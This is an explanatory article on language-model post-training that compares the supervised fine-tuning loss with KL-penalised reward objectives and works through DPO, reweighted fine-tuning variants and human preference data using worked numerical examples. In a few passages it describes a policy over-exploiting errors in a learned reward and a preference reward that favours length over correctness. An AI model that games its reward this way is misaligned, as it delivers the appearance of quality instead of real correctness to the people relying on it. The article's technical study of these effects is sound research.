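# Cross-entropy and reward objectives in language-model post-training

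## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning ask of a language model?

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, code and other documents. Post-training covers all later training and teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions or work through mathematics problems. It mainly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make a fixed set of good responses more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

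The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of why language models are post-trained. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about a governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models gave the correct name, but post-training changed which continuation of the prompt was likely.

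### From token probabilities to a policy

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the response so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report from Meta on a model for consumer hardware, gives the model's vocabulary size as 202,048 tokens. To write a response, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

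Because every token has a probability, so does every complete response. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response, which consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ. π is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set π. All post-training moves probability from some responses to others, and the methods differ in how they determine which responses should gain it.

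### The SFT loss

SFT needs a dataset of prompts with an expert response to each. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. For every pair, training computes −log π(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert response, and the SFT loss is the average of this quantity over the dataset:

SFT loss = average over expert pairs (x, y) of −log π(y|x)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the expert response, and it grows without limit as the probability of that response approaches zero. It is also called the cross-entropy loss because, at each position, it is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a target that puts all its weight on the expert's token.

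The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so one can read the loss token by token. Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the expert response "It is Paris", and suppose that the model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Token in the expert response | Probability from the model | −log of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.11 |
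| Paris | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| end of response | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.072 | 2.63 |

The probability of the whole response is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.072, and −log 0.072 is 2.63, the sum of the last column. If a training step raises the probability of "It" from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss on this response falls to 1.94.

Most of the loss in this example comes from the word "It", which has nothing to do with geography. Suppose the model had assigned a probability of 0.7 to "Paris" as the first token, as the start of a one-word answer. That answer would also be correct, but the loss doesn't take this into account. Training can raise the probability of "It" only by lowering the total probability of the other tokens, and "Paris" has most of that probability. The SFT loss measures agreement with one particular text, regardless of whether another text would have been just as good.

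Two practical details matter later. Training normally leaves the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to write responses and does not spend effort learning to predict users' questions. And for a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, the expert response contains the working as well. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write such a response as a long chain of reasoning followed by a final answer, with the same loss summed over all of it. The few tokens that state the answer then count for no more, each, than any token in the working. (Some researchers divide the sum by the length of the response, so that long responses do not dominate the average.)

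### The reward objective

For RL the developers supply prompts and a way of scoring, and no responses at all. The current model writes the responses, which is what researchers mean when they describe the training as on-policy. The quantity to maximise, in the form that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use to cover most current methods, is:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

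The reward r(x, y) is a single number that scores the whole response y to the prompt x. E is the expected value, here the average over prompts from the training set and the policy π's possible responses to them. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model that RL started from, usually one trained with SFT. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and developers choose the number β to set how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

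The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is the sum, over all responses y, of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)). This is the average, over responses drawn from P, of how much more probable each response is under P than under Q, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A small example shows how the reward and the KL penalty trade off. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. If training moves the policy to 90% correct, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.37. (Swapping the two distributions would give 0.51, and a penalty in that order would discourage different departures from the reference model.) With β = 1, the objective is 0.50 for a policy identical to the reference model, 0.53 for the 90% policy, and only 0.31 for a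 policy that is always correct, because its penalty is 0.69. The objective is highest when the policy is correct about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always being correct falls to 0.07, and the best policy is almost always correct.

Developers penalize a model for drifting from its starting point because the reward is seldom exactly what they want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) added this penalty to keep the policy from over-exploiting errors in a learned reward. The penalty can also help when the reward comes from an exact check. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 with such checks. They found that models which drifted further usually scored lower on average across a broad set of tests, including tests of skills that the reward did not cover.

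In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two methods by the source of the responses: SFT learns from expert pairs that exist before training begins, while RL updates the model from its own output. The feedback also differs. SFT provides a target at every token, while RL provides one number at the end and doesn't identify which tokens earned it. But that number can be low, so RL can push the model away from a response it was inclined to give. Under a reward for naming the right city, "Paris" scores the same as the expert's "It is Paris", even though SFT was suppressing the one-word answer.

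### Two sources of reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's comparisons of responses. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through, and recommends picking the one or two points that the audience should remember. Neither is incorrect, and it is hard to imagine a program that could identify the better one, but a person who sees both can choose. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can score responses that no person has read, and its score for a response is a preference reward.

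In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For example, the model might be asked how many rolls are left when a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. The model writes out its working, and the program compares the last number in the response with the stored answer, 54. The program checks only that number, so a muddled derivation that arrives at 54 earns the full reward. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name RLVR, gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, and kept the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. Their training set held about 15,000 mathematics problems and a similar number of prompts with a checkable constraint on the form of the response, each with its own checking function. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests.

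Which source of reward developers use depends largely on the task. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies using a program on the grounds that every prompt in that model's RL training allowed an unambiguous check, so there was no need for a reward model, whose noise might swamp the useful signal. Few general assistants are trained only on tasks that can be checked this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the customary division, with rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and RLHF for the rest. However, DeepSeek now replaces the conventional reward model with a language model that judges responses against written criteria.

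### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

The standard order of SFT first and RL second became established in 2022 with InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that Ouyang and colleagues describe. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model. Finally, RL with a KL penalty used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no demonstrations or rankings. The contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even chose the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters more often than those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

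During RL, the model's scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for keeping a high probability on pretraining text. Their recipe, the first to be widely copied, therefore combined a reward and a likelihood term in one formula.

OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT later that year, and for some time post-training largely meant SFT followed by RLHF or one of its simpler substitutes. Tülu 3, an open project from the Allen Institute for AI, added the verifier in late 2024. Its recipe began with SFT on roughly a million examples. A preference stage then trained the model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. Another language model judged which response in each pair was better. The final stage was a short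 run of RLVR, which at first raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8. The clearest gain was in school mathematics, where the score rose from 84.3 to 87.6.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, centred post-training on RL with verifier rewards and alternated it with SFT. According to Lambert, its RL took only about 5% as much computing time as its pretraining, and that share has since grown quickly across the industry. Two current recipes have more stages but still put SFT before RL. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained more than ten specialist models, each by SFT and then RL in its own field, and merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Muse Glimmer went through SFT, then on-policy distillation from a larger model, then RL that combined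 reward models, verifiers and signals of task success.

The InstructGPT work also contains an early sign that a model can get worse on the cross-entropy objective while improving on the reward objective. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, meaning the model was getting worse at predicting new expert responses. Training would normally stop there, but they continued because the reward model's scores and the human ratings were still improving, and they chose their final SFT model by its reward score.

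In 2022 this was a detail of model selection. It matters more now because developers of reasoning models routinely alternate between the two methods, as Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, but SFT raises the probability of what an expert wrote, while RL raises the probability of whatever scores well. This raises the question of how much each stage undoes what the previous one achieved.

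## How do the cross-entropy and reward objectives differ, and when do they coincide?

How much one stage of training undoes another depends on the distribution over responses that each stage moves the model toward. If training ran to completion, the SFT loss and the KL-penalised reward would each lead to one particular distribution, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose experts answer a math problem in one of three ways. Half write A, a short correct solution, 30% write B, a long correct solution, and 20% write C, which is nearly as long as B but wrong.

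### SFT minimises the forward KL

Write p(y) for the probability that an expert gives response y to this prompt. Over many demonstrations, the average SFT loss approaches the sum of −p(y) log π(y) over all responses. Adding and subtracting the term p log p splits that sum in two:

−Σ p log π = Σ p log(p/π) − Σ p log p = KL(p ‖ π) + H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the experts' responses, a measure of how varied they are. Training the model cannot change H(p), so lowering the SFT loss means lowering KL(p ‖ π). Researchers call this the forward KL because the target distribution, p, comes first. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) presents this derivation alongside the matching one for RL.

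For the three solutions H(p) is 1.03. The loss reaches that floor when the model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and it can go no lower. A perfectly trained model therefore gets the problem wrong a fifth of the time. A model that always wrote A would always be right, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to two solutions that experts do write. (Real datasets usually hold one response per prompt, so the spread of expert behaviour shows up only across similar prompts.)

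### RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL

For a single prompt, the reward objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Now define a new distribution. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the constant Z that makes the results sum to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

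J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π\* as the posterior. Under this formula, an extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

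No network can represent every distribution, so training may never reach π\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also proves that, within any restricted set of policies, the policy with the highest J has the lowest reverse KL divergence to the target, KL(π ‖ π\*).

The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot match its target. If the target is the experts' 50/30/20 split and the policy always writes A, the forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is only 0.69 because it averages over what the policy writes, and the policy never writes B or C. Lambert describes the forward direction as mode-covering and the reverse as mode-seeking. A policy can achieve a low reverse KL by producing one likely kind of response and leaving out others. Each divergence averages over its first distribution, which is why SFT trains on expert responses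 and RL on the model's own.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reward that makes the RL optimum equal to any chosen target distribution p. In the present notation it is r(y) = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)), which is positive for responses that the reference model produces less often than p does and negative for those it produces more often. Substituting it into the formula for π\* returns p exactly. With this reward, SFT and RL have the same optimum but minimize different divergences. In practice, the reward can't be computed for expert text because the experts' probabilities are unknown. A verifier or a reward model defines a different target, which causes most of the practical disagreement between the objectives.

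### Expected reward alone leaves ties

Some developers set β to zero, which reduces the objective to Σ π(y) r(y). This is linear in the policy because each probability is multiplied by a fixed reward. If a verifier gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, the objective equals π(A) + π(B). Moving a percentage point of probability from C to A always adds 0.01, and moving probability between A and B changes nothing. "Always A", "always B" and every mixture of the two therefore score exactly 1. Dymetman points out that a pass/fail reward leaves infinitely many policies tied for best whenever more than one response passes. If a single response has the highest reward, the only optimal policy always produces that response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

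The KL penalty breaks the tie. With the experts' distribution as the reference model and β = 0.2, "always A" scores 0.86 and "always B" scores 0.76, below the untrained reference's 0.80. A policy that drops C and keeps A and B in their original proportion, 62.5% to 37.5%, scores 0.955, within a thousandth of the maximum. This policy is the reference model restricted to responses that pass, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches the filtered model.

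Setting β to zero removes that preference, so where the policy ends up depends on the path of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that on-policy RL tends to reach solutions close to the starting model in KL. But the policy also drifts toward responses that were already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that under idealised gradient ascent, the network's internal score for each response rises at a rate of π(y) times the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. A and B have the same advantage, but A's score rises faster because A is more common. Starting from 50/30/20, their equation gives roughly 78% A and 21% B when accuracy reaches 99%, whereas the filtered model would keep the ratio at five to three.

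### Three signals on one problem

We can use the formula for π\* to compare the signals directly. Let the reference model be a perfectly trained SFT model, so that it matches the experts, and let β be 0.2. Suppose developers have both the verifier and a preference model that rewards length, which scores A at 0.2, B at 1.0 and C at 0.8.

For the verifier, exp(r/β) is 148.4 for A and B and 1 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 74.2, 44.5 and 0.2, and dividing each weight by their sum, 118.9, gives the optimal probabilities. For the preference model, exp(r/β) is 2.7 for A, 148.4 for B and 54.6 for C, so the weights are 1.4, 44.5 and 10.9, and their sum is 56.8.

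| Optimum of | A (short, correct) | B (long, correct) | C (wrong) | Correct | Mean preference score | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT loss | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Verifier reward | 62.4% | 37.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| Preference reward | 2.4% | 78.4% | 19.2% | 80.8% | 0.94 | 2.27 |

SFT preserved how often experts use each approach, so it also kept their errors. Nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes C from the other two approaches.

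Training with the verifier's reward removed C almost entirely. The ratio of A to B stayed at five to three, its value after SFT, because the verifier doesn't measure length or clarity and gives both answers the same reward. At this optimum, the model keeps the stylistic preferences among correct answers that it learned during SFT.

The preference model nearly eliminated the short correct solution that half the experts wrote, and the wrong solution is now eight times as common as that one. A developer who tracked only the mean preference score would see a large improvement, from 0.56 to 0.94, but accuracy rose only from 80% to 80.8%.

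Each reward optimum also scores worse on the other measures. The verifier optimum has a lower preference score than the SFT model and a much higher SFT loss. Most of that loss comes from response C, which experts give a fifth of the time and the policy now almost never gives. Another round of SFT on the same experts would raise the share of wrong answers back toward 20%, a small example of the interference between stages that researchers have proved more generally.

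### The SFT update as a policy gradient

Despite their different targets, one can write the two training updates in the same form. RL usually follows the policy gradient, which is the average over the model's own responses of

r(y) · ∇log π(y)

Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the network's weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of y. An SFT step on an expert response y\* follows ∇log π(y\*), with no reward and no sampling. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turn it into an average over the model's responses by multiplying and dividing by π(y):

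∇log π(y\*) = average over y from π of [ 1{y = y\*} / π(y) ] · ∇log π(y)

The symbol 1{y = y\*} equals 1 if the model writes the expert response word for word, and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term takes the place of the reward, so SFT is a policy gradient with an implicit reward of 1/π(y) for an exact match. In the earlier example, "It is Paris" had a probability of 0.072, so the model would write it about once in 14 tries and receive an implicit reward of 13.9 each time.

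This identity equates two updates, but it does not give the two methods the same goal. The implicit reward changes whenever the model changes, and its average is 1 under every policy that can produce the expert response, so training cannot increase the average. Wu and colleagues present the identity as a tool for theoretical analysis. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the same update without the division, as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every expert token has an advantage of 1.

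Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaker generalisation to the factor 1/π, which gives the most weight to expert text to which the model assigns low probability. They propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The multiplier cancels the 1/π, so DFT in effect maximises the probability of each expert token rather than its logarithm.

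The network first gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities with a function called the softmax. For an expert token with probability p, SFT pushes its score up with a force of 1 − p, and DFT with a force of p(1 − p):

| Token | Probability | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| end of response | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

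Under SFT the uninformative "It" receives four times the push of "Paris", and under DFT the two are equal. The SFT push never exceeds 1, so the factor 1/π inflates updates less than it appears to. DFT differs most from SFT on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and it nearly ignores them. A token with a probability of 1% receives a push of 0.99 under SFT and about 0.01 under DFT.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem:

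| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

They also trained the smallest Qwen model on about 140,000 of its own correct responses. DFT averaged 35.43, compared with 23.97 for ordinary SFT on the same kind of data and 32.00 for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an on-policy RL method. GRPO compares several sampled responses to one prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average.

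These are large gains for a one-line change, but the theory explains only part of them. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole response, yet only the token-level version worked. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses, the smallest Qwen model averaged 15.75, slightly below its score before training. The choice of data also matters. On a better set of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the same model reached 29.16 with ordinary SFT and 38.19 with DFT, so most of SFT's apparent weakness disappeared, although DFT kept a lead. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that SFT on long reasoning solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, from 11.25 to 22.08. In the DFT experiments, SFT had lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that competition from 6.68 to 2.48.

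DFT fails to teach a model new facts because it puts little weight on improbable tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. In a later comparison on mathematics, *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT beat SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12.35 points in average accuracy over 16 attempts, but fell 1.66 points behind in the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

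Whether improbable expert text should get less weight is unsettled. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same analogy but arrives at nearly the opposite rule. It treats SFT as a policy gradient whose reward is always 1 and whose baseline is 0, then replaces the baseline with the model's current success probability. A problem the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9. Sinha and colleagues add to RL the factor that DFT removes from SFT. They divide the reward by the probability of the outcome so that common answers don't crowd out equally good rare ones.

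### SFT on filtered responses

The two objectives are more closely related when developers choose the training responses by reward. They sample responses from the reference model, keep those that pass the verifier, and run ordinary SFT on them. Adapting a result from older RL work, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that this raises a lower bound on expected reward.

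Their argument begins by writing the policy's expected reward as an average over samples from the reference model, each weighted by how much more likely the policy is to produce it:

E_π[r] = E_π₀[ (π(y)/π₀(y)) · r(y) ]

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio π/π₀, and assuming that rewards are never negative, gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π₀[ r(y) · (1 + log π(y) − log π₀(y)) ]

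With a pass/fail reward, failed responses contribute nothing to the right-hand side. It equals the pass rate times the average of log π(y) over the responses that passed, plus terms that do not involve the policy. This average is the negative of the SFT loss on the filtered data, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) follows the same steps with a reward for matching the expert response exactly.

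On the three-solution problem, the filter removes C and leaves A and B in a ratio of five to three. The SFT optimum is this filtered model, with 62.5% A and 37.5% B, and KL-penalised RL approaches the same policy as β goes to zero. The two objectives thus share a target when the reward is pass/fail and responses are sampled from the reference model, although SFT uses the forward KL and RL the reverse. They can still produce different policies if the network cannot represent that target. Dymetman argues that in this case lowering β pushes RL toward a few reliably correct responses, because a small gain in accuracy counts for more in the objective than a close match to the filtered model.

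The bound is exact when training begins, since the policy equals the reference model and the ratio is 1 everywhere. It loosens as the policy moves away. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left one pays out half the time, the right one always does, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. The successful pulls contain twice as many rights as lefts, so SFT on them produces a policy that pulls left a third of the time. Evaluating the bound for several policies shows why training stops there:

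| Share of left pulls | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 1.00 | −∞ |

The reward keeps rising past the SFT solution while the bound falls. This cannot happen between whole responses to a mathematics problem, because a finished response is always right or always wrong. It can happen between ways of starting a response. If one method leads to a correct answer half the time and another nearly always does, SFT on the successes keeps using both, even though using only the second would earn more reward.

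Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying the loss on each kept response by q(y)/π₀(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the policy. As q approaches the current policy, the bound approaches the true reward. In the lever problem, each round of reweighting and retraining, if done exactly, would halve the odds of pulling left. In Qin and Springenberg's experiment, the final policy always pulled right. The weights can become extreme enough to discard most of the data, so Qin and Springenberg clip them.

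Qin and Springenberg used importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning solutions. They compared the result with a published model trained from the same starting point with ordinary SFT. iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT, 64.1% against 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 94.8% against 94.4% on MATH 500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gap amounts to three problems. The theory also applies only loosely to this experiment, because a different model wrote the solutions and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities. They used the probabilities of the model they were training instead.

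Wu and colleagues later compared DFT with iw-SFT on their five models, training iw-SFT for a single pass over the data. DFT had the higher average on four models, and iw-SFT had the higher average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60 to 37.15). Both beat ordinary SFT on most of the models. This supports their shared idea that SFT improves when its weights depend on the current policy, but it does not establish which weighting is right.

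Neither modification provides the training signal that RL gets from failed responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtered SFT as minimizing cross-entropy toward a reward-weighted version of the data's distribution. Without negative examples, the objective favors policies that stay near the source of their data, so developers can make only limited progress before they must sample again.

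### How much one response can teach

The two signals also differ in how much information they carry. The SFT loss of 2.63 nats on "It is Paris" equals 3.8 bits, spread over four tokens. A 5,000-token worked solution with an average loss of 0.3 nats per token would contain about 2,200 bits that the model failed to predict. A pass/fail verdict on a solution of the same length carries at most one bit.

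It usually carries less. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives from this that a verdict is most informative, on average, when the model passes half the time. It then carries 1 bit, compared with about 0.81 bits when two responses in eight pass and about 0.54 when one does. At a pass rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits because almost every verdict is a failure, which was nearly certain anyway. A success carries 6.6 bits, but it takes about a hundred responses to find one.

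Counting bits in this way overstates the advantage of demonstrations. Much of what a model fails to predict in an expert's text is wording. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a related point about training in which a teacher model grades every token of a student's response. Two positions in a response can lead to nearly the same change to the weights, and other changes may reflect quirks of that one response, so the student can learn far fewer distinct things than there are graded tokens.

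*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that when a model samples k responses to a prompt in RL, the useful information is k times the entropy of the reward, which is at most k bits for a pass/fail reward. Averaging over many samples separates the features of a response that affect success, which correlate with the reward, from irrelevant ones, which do not. SFT has no comparable way to separate them, so the model must learn the expert's phrasing along with the method. The paper hypothesises that this is why SFT does worse than RL when training can adjust very few parameters.

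## What does a reward learned from human preferences measure, and where does it fail?

The three-solution example used invented preference scores. Developers get real scores by fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. These scores predict which response raters would choose, which differs from quality when raters disagree, make mistakes or share a preference for irrelevant features.

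### From choices to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single score, r, for a whole response. Developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

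P(first response preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If the first response scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. This is a cross-entropy loss, like the SFT loss, but its target is a rater's choice between two texts rather than the next token. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first response, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, 0.58. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.86, because the model would be too confident that raters prefer the first response when 27 of them disagreed.

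The gap between two responses' reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other. It depends on how many raters notice a difference, not on how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters reject a response because they spot a misspelt name, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% reject one because they spot a serious flaw in its argument, the gap is 0.4.

Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, because every response's weight grows by the same factor, which the constant Z cancels. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The size of the differences does matter, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in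 *Reward Bias Substitution*. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

In the last step, RL trains the policy on these scores, which can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β is 0.2:

| Score gap | Raters who prefer the first response | Share of the first response after RL |
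|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.995% |

With β = 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' split exactly. Sharpening the split helps when the minority of raters made mistakes, but does harm when the majority slightly prefers something undesirable.

### DPO: the same objective as a supervised loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the rearranged formula for the optimal policy, r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with the policy in training in place of π\*, gives

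DPO loss = average of −log σ( β log[π(y_c)/π₀(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π₀(y_r)] )

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed dataset, as they would the SFT loss. The policy also serves as the reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Fitting a 73% preference therefore shifts the odds between the two responses as much as a score gap of 1 does in RL.

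Each DPO step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, while SFT on the chosen responses would only push their probability up. The push is strongest on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order, and it weakens as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable.

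In the DPO paper's tests on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO, then the standard RL algorithm. Tülu 3 used DPO for its preference stage. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data is plentiful and the networks are flexible enough. DPO therefore inherits any bias in the raters' choices.

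### What raters choose

Raters often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. If every pair of reports were equally contested, the 71.4% rate would correspond to experts splitting about 83% to 17% on each pair, or a score gap of 1.6. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts or daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs.

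People also change their own preferences when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This consistency was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that many slight preferences are close to guesses. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a preference for one response. If annotators must choose a response in every pair, the dataset doesn't record this uncertainty.

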